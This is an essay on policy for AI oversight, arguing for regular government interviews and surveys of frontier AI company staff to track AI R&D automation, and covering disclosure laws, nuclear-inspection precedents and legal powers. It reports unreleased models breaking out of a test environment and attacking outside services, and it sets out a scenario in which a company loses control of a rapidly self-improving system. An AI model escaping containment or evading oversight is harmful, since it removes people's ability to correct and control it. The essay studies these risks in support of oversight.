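# Interviews and Surveys of AI Company Staff as a Source of Government Awareness of Frontier AI Risks

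## What governments can see of AI development inside companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments that want to prepare for misuse of these models, or for accidents with them, need to know what the models can do and how quickly they are improving. The companies' technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build, test and run the models, know this best, and some researchers have proposed that governments interview them regularly. How much the interviews would add depends on what officials can already learn by other means, and they can learn rather little about the use of AI to do AI research.

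### AI research and its automation

Research at most frontier companies is divided between two jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the company's limited computing power. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, monitor the runs to prevent crashes, fix bugs and collect data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this division. It reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

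AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do any of this research and development work, from writing code to choosing experiments. It ranges from an engineer having a model draft a single function to AI systems running the whole process without people. Companies are somewhere in between and are automating more of the work. One employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new training environments (simulated tasks on which future models learn by trial and error), far more than he could have made by himself. A year later, some examples were closer to the work of a scientist. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

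Governments have reason to worry about AI speeding up AI research. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons, would arrive sooner, and everyone outside the company would have less time to notice them and prepare. The improved models may then speed up the research again. Automating research could also weaken oversight inside the company. Researchers who delegate the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while the AI systems produce more code and experiments than anyone has time to review. A model with goals its makers never intended could then shape its successors without anybody noticing.

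*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that automation could also improve oversight. AI systems leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which human employees would not accept. Automation might free researchers to spend more time checking results. It might also speed up work on defences more than work on dangerous capabilities, though safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure than capability.

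Experts disagree just as much about the size of the effect. Some at the CSET workshop described a future in which each productivity gain helps produce the next, so that a 20% boost grows to tenfold and then a hundredfold. The process might instead stall if the extra research output is too small to produce the next round of improvement. Bottlenecks might also limit the gain, as Amdahl's law in computer science describes. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still goes only twice as fast. Or researchers might keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, in which case progress could be very rapid with people still central to it.

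Evidence is of limited help in settling this, because people on each side can interpret most of it to fit their view. When a model uses a mouse and keyboard badly, people who expect slow progress attribute it to a limit in the model's general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame clumsy software that somebody will soon fix. The measurements also conflict. In August 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new and higher trendline, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. In November, AP (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

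### Why outsiders learn late

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it releases that model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that outsiders can use, provided the company relies on them for sensitive work such as research or safety testing. The wider definition seems more useful here, since a model still influences the development of its successors after it is released.

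The model that staff use may also differ from the one customers get. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. They can also give internal systems permissions that customers' chatbots would not have, such as the ability to change experimental code or launch a training run. So even a careful study of the public product can give a poor idea of the AI systems used inside the company.

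The delay arises because a company's staff start working with a newly trained model before the company tests it, adds safeguards and decides whether and when to sell it. After a public release, outsiders learn about the model from user complaints, academic tests, press coverage and competitors' analyses. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of this information, and that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

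According to Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten. Part of such a delay can be responsible, and OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4, but a government without inside knowledge remains uninformed whatever the reason. More recent gaps have been shorter because competition pushes companies to release models sooner. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after it began using the model internally, though it had not released it. Shlegeris guesses that, for information relevant to safety, a job inside a frontier company is about as useful as being able to see two and a half months ahead. He is well connected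 and hears a good deal of gossip, so an official with fewer industry contacts presumably starts further behind.

Shlegeris also expected the gap to widen again if one company got far ahead of its rivals and felt less pressure to release. There are signs that it is widening, though insiders cite safety concerns instead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that staff were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In one publicly known case, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026),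 half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% thought companies would release them.

### The ordinary sources and their gaps

A government can test models itself. In the United States, *Executive Order 14409* (2026) set up a classified scheme for measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), agencies ask the developer of any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days' access before its first release to selected partners. Such early knowledge can matter. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let the government approve access customer by customer.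 But the classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, participation is voluntary, and the 30 days are counted back from a release, so there is no access period for a model that a company never intends to release. Testing a model also can't show how much of the company's research the model is doing.

Companies also report on themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, require regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that regulators receive these summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. In 2026, the evaluation organisation METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, together with extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from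 its models in mid-July was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for reaching or rejecting that view. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

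Regulators receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong, and only if the law counts it as an incident. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose these events. Incident reports would also miss a steady rise in the models' capabilities if no accident occurred.

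Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would prefer to hide. However, most legal protection for them centres on illegal conduct, and Toner and colleagues warn that employees may therefore keep quiet about alarming but lawful conduct. The rapid automation of research is lawful, so employees may not report it. Whistleblowing also depends on somebody deciding to come forward, so when officials receive no reports, they cannot tell whether there was anything to report.

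That leaves public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They are cheap, repeatable and often the first sign of a new ability. But Chan and colleagues point out that real research has vague goals, runs for a long time and needs coordination between projects, while benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined software tasks. Some of the answers may have leaked into a model's training data. Models also become too capable for the tests to measure much further progress, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas and setting a direction, the upper levels of research work.

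### What companies choose to tell

The CSET workshop concluded that access to evidence about AI R&D automation was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Toner and colleagues suggest that companies have little incentive to spend money collecting this information, and that what they do collect may be commercially sensitive, since how a company uses AI in its research is part of its competitive advantage. Companies may also choose what to publish to support a story that attracts investors. Mandatory disclosure might not solve the problem. Some participants with government experience spoke well of what companies already shared informally, and strict disclosure duties could give the companies' lawyers more say over what is released.

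IFP, in August 2026, built on the workshop's findings and sorted the missing information into five categories:

1. General AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how internally deployed models perform on long or messy tasks, and how much each ingredient of training contributes to progress.
2. Capabilities specific to AI research, from coding and chip design to generating ideas and managing a team's work.
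3. Each company's own automation of research. This includes changes in research staffing, the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, how often a human reviews the results, the gap between internal and public models, and "qualitative impressions from AI researchers".
4. The company's practices for managing the risks of automated research, and the incidents that arise from it.
5. Model behaviour specifications, the documents that set out the values and rules a company trains its models to follow.

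Companies have no legal duty to disclose the vast majority of this information. The state laws require them to disclose parts of the fourth category, and some companies voluntarily publish their behaviour specifications.

IFP's list consists largely of computing budgets and test scores, but it also includes researchers' impressions. The CSET workshop had already rated this indicator as both especially valuable and especially feasible to collect now, a rating that few others received. Toner and colleagues write that researchers have "front-row seats". They can describe which parts of the work still need a person and how that has changed since the last model, which spending figures don't show. The workshop report adds that subjective impressions are sometimes misleading. Staff also have incomplete information, because companies keep some projects secret from their own employees, and an engineer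 at one company may know no more about a competitor than an outsider does.

### Ways of asking

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D but, as IFP notes, gives no specific justification. An official reading it would learn what the signatories believed but very little about what they had seen.

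Officials can learn about the second of these through semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a fixed list of topics but can ask follow-up questions freely. For example, an official might ask every engineer which tasks the newest internal model has taken over in the past month. If one says that the model now chooses which experiments to run, the official can ask who checks its choices and how often those choices turn out badly.

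A survey is less flexible than an interview, but it puts the same questions to many people, so an analyst can count the answers and compare them between teams or over time. Chan and colleagues propose that companies regularly survey their researchers on how they use AI and how much more productive it makes them on each task. If the teams that train new models reported large gains and the safety teams reported small ones, that would be a warning that safety work was falling behind.

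Interviews and surveys mostly yield self-reports, which are people's own estimates or descriptions rather than measurements made by someone else. For example, a successful machine learning researcher at the CSET workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The remark does not show how much of his week he spends on such tasks.

Most of these questions are meant to measure uplift, or how many times more a person or team achieves with AI tools than without them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a mean productivity uplift of 4x among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. Charnock and colleagues cite this figure as the sort of summary a company can publish without giving away its secrets. Read literally, it means that the average user got four times as much done. But the number depends heavily on whether "more" refers to speed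 or to the value of the work, and on how uplift is measured. Chan and colleagues treat researchers' self-reports as a lighter and less objective substitute for experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

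## The case for regular government interviews with company staff

In 2024, the policy researcher Akash Wasil and several co-authors proposed that the US government regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies. Their paper *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* (2024) is about the interviews themselves. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarises the proposal as the first of ten recommendations for handling sudden national security threats from AI.

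### Whom to ask, and what

Wasil and colleagues want officials to talk to researchers at the three to five leading developers, for example once a month. They suggest two agencies for the job: the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The interviewers would ask about:

- the most impressive capabilities that staff have seen
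- how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and development
- the capabilities that most worry staff from a national security point of view
- the company's safety plans and safety culture

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some experience with interviews. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) gives takeaways from expert interviews about what still prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. But that was a research project, and Wasil's proposal is closer to a routine inspection.

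With regular interviews, the government doesn't have to wait for somebody to decide to come forward, as it does with whistleblowing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) warns that an organisation determined to hide something might physically or digitally block its employees from contacting the authorities, and suggests regular in-person interviews as one way around this. Employees may also reveal something unintentionally, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. An engineer who sees nothing alarming in letting a model launch its own training runs wouldn't call a hotline about it, but might well mention it when an official asks what has changed since last month.

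Interviews also need no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways for countries to check each other's AI projects and found that the vast majority would need years of research before use. They expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, from how a company develops its models to how many chips a factory makes. However, an interviewer checking compliance with an agreement knows what a violation would be, while an official trying to find out whether anything dangerous is happening has a vaguer task.

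### Detection, escalation and response

Wasil and colleagues divide emergency preparedness into three steps. Detection means government officials receive information about a threat. Escalation means those officials recognise the information as threatening and pass it to senior people. Response means the government intervenes effectively and in time.

Interviews only help a government detect risks. To help it act on the warnings it receives, the paper also recommends an AI emergency office, briefings and training for officials, written plans with set triggers for activating them, regular drills, and a clear division of duties between agencies.

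The paper's main scenario shows how the steps could go wrong. A company's previous model, working as an assistant, made the company's research and development two to three times faster. The model could propose hypotheses and experiments and write much of the code by itself. Preliminary estimates suggest that the new model brings a tenfold speed-up, and many researchers at the company feel that explosive growth has begun. A few are very worried about national security, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

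Competition then pushes the company to hand much of its research to the new model. The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause so that oversight can catch up, but the leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful rival would soon build the same thing. Researchers understand fewer and fewer of the experiments. The system becomes far more intelligent than the best human scientists within a few days to a few months, and the company loses control of it.

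Wasil and colleagues offer this as a plausible scenario for testing the government's readiness, though they call the particular AI takeover it describes quite unlikely. The early part looks less remote than it did in 2024. An outside group has found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this figure isn't directly comparable to the scenario's speed-up because the company was already using AI in both years. OpenAI's unreleased models have also broken out of a test environment, which the safety team in the scenario fears its model will soon be able to do.

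### What a test report would leave out

When Wasil and colleagues wrote their paper, an executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require companies to run any tests, or to report a worrying capability that staff noticed in some other way, such as during their daily work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

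Even a full set of test results would be a poor guide to what was happening in the scenario. The results might show that the new model was very good at research tasks, but not that the company's research was now going ten times as fast, because that also depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for, and how much computing power they have. An official who had asked staff every month how much faster research was going would have heard "two or three times" for a while and then, suddenly, "ten". The official might also have heard about the safety team's request and the leadership's refusal, which would not appear in test results.

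A second scenario makes the point better, I think it fair to say, because the formal record in it is reassuring.

In a hypothetical case, a company tests a model before publishing its weights (the numbers that anyone can use to run or modify the model) and finds dangerous biological capabilities. Engineers add safeguards, and further tests suggest that they work. Some of the company's scientists still doubt that the safeguards will withstand new ways of prompting or retraining the model, but the executives side with the less worried scientists and release the weights. Within months, somebody finds an easy way around the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Officials who read a report of the test results would have learned only that the safeguards had passed, but they could have learned of the doubts by interviewing the scientists.

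However, some scientists will doubt almost any safeguard, so officials would hear such warnings before many releases that turned out fine. The interviewer would have to ask what specifically the doubters thought would fail and whether anyone had tested it.

The warning could still get lost inside the government. Wasil and colleagues imagine a junior official who receives a worrying report and doesn't know where to send it, or who sends it to a superior who lacks the background to see why it matters. Senior officials would immediately understand a warning that a model can help make a biological weapon, but a report that a model has become very good at machine learning research sounds more like good news for the company. In the main scenario, some security officials have heard of an intelligence explosion, meaning a sudden and rapid improvement in AI capabilities, but consider it a lower priority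 than China. So officials may be most likely to dismiss warnings about AI R&D automation, the subject they most need to hear about from staff.

A monthly schedule is also slow for this scenario. If research is going ten times as fast, the company does as much between interviews as it would have done in ten months unassisted, and it might lose control of its model before the next interview. Officials would therefore need to react while staff were still reporting a speed-up of two or three times, or at least start asking weekly once the reported speed-up began to rise.

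### Nuclear plants and aviation

Wasil and colleagues point to nuclear and aviation oversight as precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats interviewing as a skill and has a guide to it, *Gathering Inspection Information Through Interviews* (2010). In its training slides, the NRC tells inspectors to encourage full answers and to repeat an answer in their own words to check their understanding. It also warns them to stay unbiased, because plant workers will discuss the questions among themselves, which may affect how the next person approaches the interview. Staff at an AI company would surely do the same, since they sit together and share chat channels.

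Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual*, assessments of a plant's safety culture combine interviews with structured observation, document reviews and case studies. One aim is to discover the workplace's unwritten rules, which may differ from its official procedures. An AI company could likewise require a person to review all AI-written code, while everyone there knows that the reviewer approves it without checking.

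The NRC also stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Wasil and colleagues recommend a version of this for AI companies, in which government auditors would attend staff meetings, see security-relevant information and conduct regular interviews. IFP has since similarly proposed that CAISI place its own staff inside the companies. Unlike a monthly visitor, an embedded official can check what staff say in an interview against what happens in the office the next day.

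Wasil and colleagues cite material from the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of auditors using interviews to assess safety. Interviews are also common elsewhere in US transport regulation. Most inspections by the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration involve them, according to the agency's field manual (PHMSA, 2010). The manual also covers what investigators should do if a company refuses them entry or suddenly interrupts an inspection.

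An official visiting an AI company would have no such procedure. Nuclear inspectors have legal access to the plants, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have an explicit right to interview a facility's staff, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. Wasil's proposal includes no comparable power, and whether the US government could compel AI researchers to answer is a separate legal question.

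The comparison also fails because nuclear and aviation inspectors have settled standards. An aviation inspector can ask a mechanic whether he followed the maintenance manual. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025) directs inspectors to find the causes of declining performance before it creates an undue risk, which assumes an agreed definition of good performance. At an AI company, the danger comes from improving performance, and nobody has agreed how much improvement is too much. IFP found in 2026 that the government and the companies had no agreed guidelines for managing a rapid rise in capabilities caused by automated research.

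Each company instead has its own capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Chan and colleagues quote two that are hard to compare. Anthropic's was compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold was having the same effect as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A researcher could say from experience whether OpenAI's description fits, but to answer for Anthropic's, she would need to know about progress across the whole company, and probably the whole field.

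### The argument's four premises

Put as an argument, the case for interviews looks like this:

1. Technical staff learn of dangerous developments before the government otherwise would.
2. They will tell an interviewer what they know.
3. Officials will understand what they hear and pass it to someone with authority.
4. The government can then act in time to make a difference.

If all four hold, regular interviews would help the government prevent a disaster or prepare for one.

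Staff learn about new models first, because companies use them internally for weeks or months before outsiders see them. The companies reveal some of what they learn in that time. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs in its current systems that AI is speeding up AI development, and acknowledges that governments need to see how capabilities are evolving. But an engineer could give an official much more specific information about her own team.

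Automation could reduce what staff are able to tell interviewers. In Wasil's scenario, the researchers gradually stop understanding the experiments that the AI system runs. They can still report that they have lost track, which is an important warning, but they can no longer say what the system is doing. Interviews would be most informative while people still do enough of the work to describe it.

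**Staff will talk.** This depends on legal protection and on how candid people are with officials, but interviewing more people helps. Suppose officials interview 20 people at a company, and each has only a 10% chance of mentioning a sudden speed-up. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one person mentions it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Most employees in the scenario aren't worried, because they expect to solve safety problems as they go along, but they could still say how much faster they are working.

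The 88% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A company could bring it close to zero by telling all 20 people to avoid the subject.

**Officials will understand.** This is probably the weakest premise at present. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a key finding was that the government cannot verify frontier AI companies' claims. IST's report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), says the institute ran the survey because it was concerned that the conversation about AI was "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes an "urgent shortage" of government staff with the expertise to respond to fast-moving AI security problems. Horizon was announcing a fellowship to fill such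 posts, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, but the think tanks' assessments agree with it.

Hiring experts quickly is hard. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how US agencies could bring in outside talent during a crisis. One of the most promising options allows an agency to share the cost of borrowed staff, but it excludes people from for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Another lets agencies appoint experts and consultants from the private sector, but these appointees can't do work that regular employees already do.

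Wasil and colleagues note that officials need technical knowledge as well as practice in forecasting capabilities and thinking through how a capability could lead to harm. A good machine learning engineer might understand what an interviewee said and still not see why the White House should hear about it. The reporting line also matters, and IFP recommends giving CAISI direct contact with a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

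There are fewer chances to catch a warning when officials review the answers than during the interviews. Twenty employees can each mention the speed-up, but the same two or three officials may review all their answers. If those officials don't understand why it matters, interviewing another twenty people will not help much.

**Action can follow in time.** Wasil and colleagues want the government, within 48 hours of detecting an intelligence explosion, to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. They acknowledge that the government may need to have the authority and information for this in advance. It probably does not have them. Respondents to the IST survey named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest impediments to confronting AI-driven threats. Proposed reforms may not fix this. The Institute for Security and Technology's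 *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed federal framework that would make CAISI testing mandatory before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release it if CAISI missed the deadline.

The government can take useful steps short of a halt, though. It could ask for access to the internal model, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, or informally pressure a company, as it did when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. These steps require less authority, and the government can take them on weaker evidence. I expect most of the practical value of interviews to come from them.

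### Objections and replies

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Suppose officials interview 20 people at each of five companies every month, and each interview takes two officials half a day, including the write-up. That comes to 100 working days a month, or about five full-time staff. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and a budget of at least $84 million a year, so the interviews would take up a small part of its staff and budget. Each interview would take an hour or two of a company employee's time. Finding the five interviewers would be harder, because they need to understand frontier research and the government has few people who do.

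Companies will also worry about trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting interviews to a narrow, agreed scope. Officials could ask how much faster a team is working and who checks the results, but not how the new training method works. A narrow scope would remove some of the freedom to ask follow-up questions, which is the main reason to choose a semi-structured interview over a questionnaire. Employees also need legal protection. According to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would let whistleblowers share possible trade secrets with oversight bodies without breaching their contracts, but would still prohibit public disclosure.

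IFP considers such concerns manageable because most frontier companies in the US and China probably already know the general technical facts about how AI progresses. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, but a researcher might describe one of these when an official asks about the most impressive thing she has seen.

Officials could leak what staff tell them in interviews. States similarly feared that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might engage in industrial espionage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes an assessment that there had been no substantiated case of such a leak since 1970, despite the very large quantity of information the agency handled. Arms control inspectors work under strict precautions, such as escorts throughout the visit and checks on their equipment. The IAEA's record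 is encouraging, but AI secrets may be easier to leak than nuclear ones. A researcher can explain some valuable ideas in a couple of sentences, which an official could remember and repeat even if the interview notes were kept secure.

Companies could coach their staff for interviews, as firms inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration already do. *Train SMEs to Survive Inspection Interviews* (FDAnews, 2014), an article on preparing subject matter experts (SMEs), warns that investigators draw conclusions from what the experts say, what they leave out and how they say it. It also sorts investigators' questions by how risky they are to answer. Some of this preparation is harmless, since inspectors learn little from a nervous scientist who rambles, but it can also teach people to give the shortest true answer.

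Interviewers can make coaching harder by asking for specific recent examples, talking to people from different teams and changing the questions between visits. If five engineers describe their work in identical phrases, they may have been coached. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* both mention that better lie detection would help, but reliable technology for it does not yet exist.

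Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to deal with. The experts in IST's survey worried that the government's dependence on industry expertise leaves it open to capture. Monthly interviews could make this worse, because officials would spend much of their time with clever, friendly people who believe in what they are building, and some officials would hope to work at the companies one day. They might come to share the companies' view of which risks are serious. Rotating interviewers between companies would help, as would having a second team that never meets the staff read the transcripts. But the government already depends on the companies for information, and much of it now comes through executives and policy staff. Hearing from engineers who disagree with one another would at least give officials more than the company's official position.

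### Surveys as a cheaper complement

Surveys would avoid some of these difficulties, because a questionnaire costs little and gives officials and staff no chance to become friends. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking AI R&D automation, including two staff surveys.

One proposed survey would ask researchers about their productivity on each kind of task, such as coding, designing experiments, analysing data or reviewing AI-generated work. They would estimate their percentage speed-up and the hours they save each week, and say how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. They would also describe how their daily work has changed and predict how much AI tools will speed up progress over the next six months. Anthropic has already asked its staff a similar question, and Chan and colleagues rate the survey as highly feasible. They expect the main difficulty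 to be that people tire of answering. They also consider the results to have low commercial sensitivity, because competitors could learn little from subjective estimates.

The answers could be wrong in either direction, because people may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it and expect more. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of the task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers, so the most thorough automation goes unreported. A survey with fixed categories can also miss new kinds of work, such as the hours people now spend reading AI systems' logs.

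The other survey covers high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run, how to divide computing power between teams, or whether to deploy a model. Staff would report whether AI proposed the options, whether they adopted its recommendation without significant changes, and what oversight they exercised. Companies could add the questions to their existing approval forms for such decisions. Chan and colleagues rate this survey as less feasible and much more sensitive than the productivity survey, because the answers reveal how a company makes strategic choices. They still recommend it for confidential reporting to governments. Their list of promising candidates for such reporting does not include the productivity survey, perhaps because companies can more easily publish those results themselves.

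Both surveys could miss a sudden change. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost all its research but still depends on people for one task, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last task might greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. An interviewer who asked staff every month what they still had to do themselves would be more likely to notice when no such tasks remained.

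Companies would collect most of these data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate the extent of automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run the researcher surveys with standardised methods. A government agency could run the surveys without depending on the company for payment, but employees might be more guarded with an official than with a contractor.

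## Legal powers to question staff and protections for those who answer

No government has a standing right to interview the technical staff of frontier AI companies. To start the monthly interviews that Wasil and colleagues proposed, officials would need the companies' consent or a power from a law written for another purpose. Employees would also have little legal protection for answering. An engineer who reports a suspected crime is better protected than one who truthfully answers an official's routine question about how her team works.

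### Powers to demand information

In the United States, the strongest candidate for a legal power to question AI company staff is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from any person by regulation or subpoena, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Read literally, it would let officials question engineers under oath. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and the Commerce Department uses it to send companies surveys they must answer.

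President Biden's executive order on AI used this Act to make developers report their red-team results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and required companies to answer follow-up questions. Those questions would have gone to the company, so lawyers and policy staff would presumably have written the answers. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The current federal testing scheme is voluntary. A survey would need a new decision to use the Act, and it might face a court challenge over whether a law about industrial capacity covers regular safety interviews. Congress also renews most of the Act for only a few years at a time.

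Officials can also compel testimony in individual investigations. Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses, and the Federal Trade Commission can question people under oath when it investigates a company for unfair or deceptive practices. These powers are useful once somebody suspects a particular problem, but they are poorly suited to asking engineers every month what has changed.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission newer powers written specifically for AI. Article 91 lets it demand documents, and any further information it needs, to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model is complying. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, enforcement starts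 in August 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how providers can meet their duties.

However, neither article mentions interviews with employees. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows the Commission to interview anyone who consents, so the lawmakers were familiar with the idea. The Commission could probably demand the results of a company's staff survey if it needed them to judge how the company was managing risk, but the AI Act gives it no express power to call in the researchers who filled in the survey.

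The American and British AI institutes depend on developers' consent. In August 2024 the US institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint safety research. The announcement mentioned no right to question staff. Britain's AISI also tests models by agreement with their developers. A bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but CAISI would still need a separate power to question anyone who declined an interview.

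### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. As Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains, the framework describes how a company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. It must cover models that the company uses internally. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it arranges. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach, and its duties begin in January 2027.

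Neither law requires a company to disclose how much of its research AI is doing. IFP notes that they require no disclosures specific to automated R&D, not even indirect signals that would help with oversight. A company could hand most of its experiments to a model and still comply by sending a summary that rates the risk as low. SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly, counting a loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, which helps explain why OpenAI would not have had to report its models' escape in July 2026.

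### The federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, comes closest to creating a right to interview staff. Its main duties would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to records, systems and "personnel". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. This organisation would have similar access, examine internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months.

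Auditors would question the staff, but officials could find out what the staff said. The Commerce Department could ask for the unredacted verification report and its supporting materials, which might include interview notes. It could also order an extra assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk. This arrangement could work as a slower version of Wasil's proposal if the auditors asked about automation and the department read the notes. The companies would choose and pay the auditors, though the bill forbids them to make an annual auditor's pay depend on the findings. The first annual audits would be due a year after the bill became law, and the first verification work a year after the department licensed an organisation with capacity to take on clients.

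The bill would also require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm. Its author, who is not a lawyer, thinks any model that broke out of its test environment would count as an incident.

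Employees could use the bill's confidential incident channel, since it is open to the public. But the department would have to review every report from a developer, while it "may" review those from anyone else. The bill also contains no protection against retaliation. Its predecessor, a June discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (2026), included such protection in a section on whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee protections among the draft's main requirements for developers.

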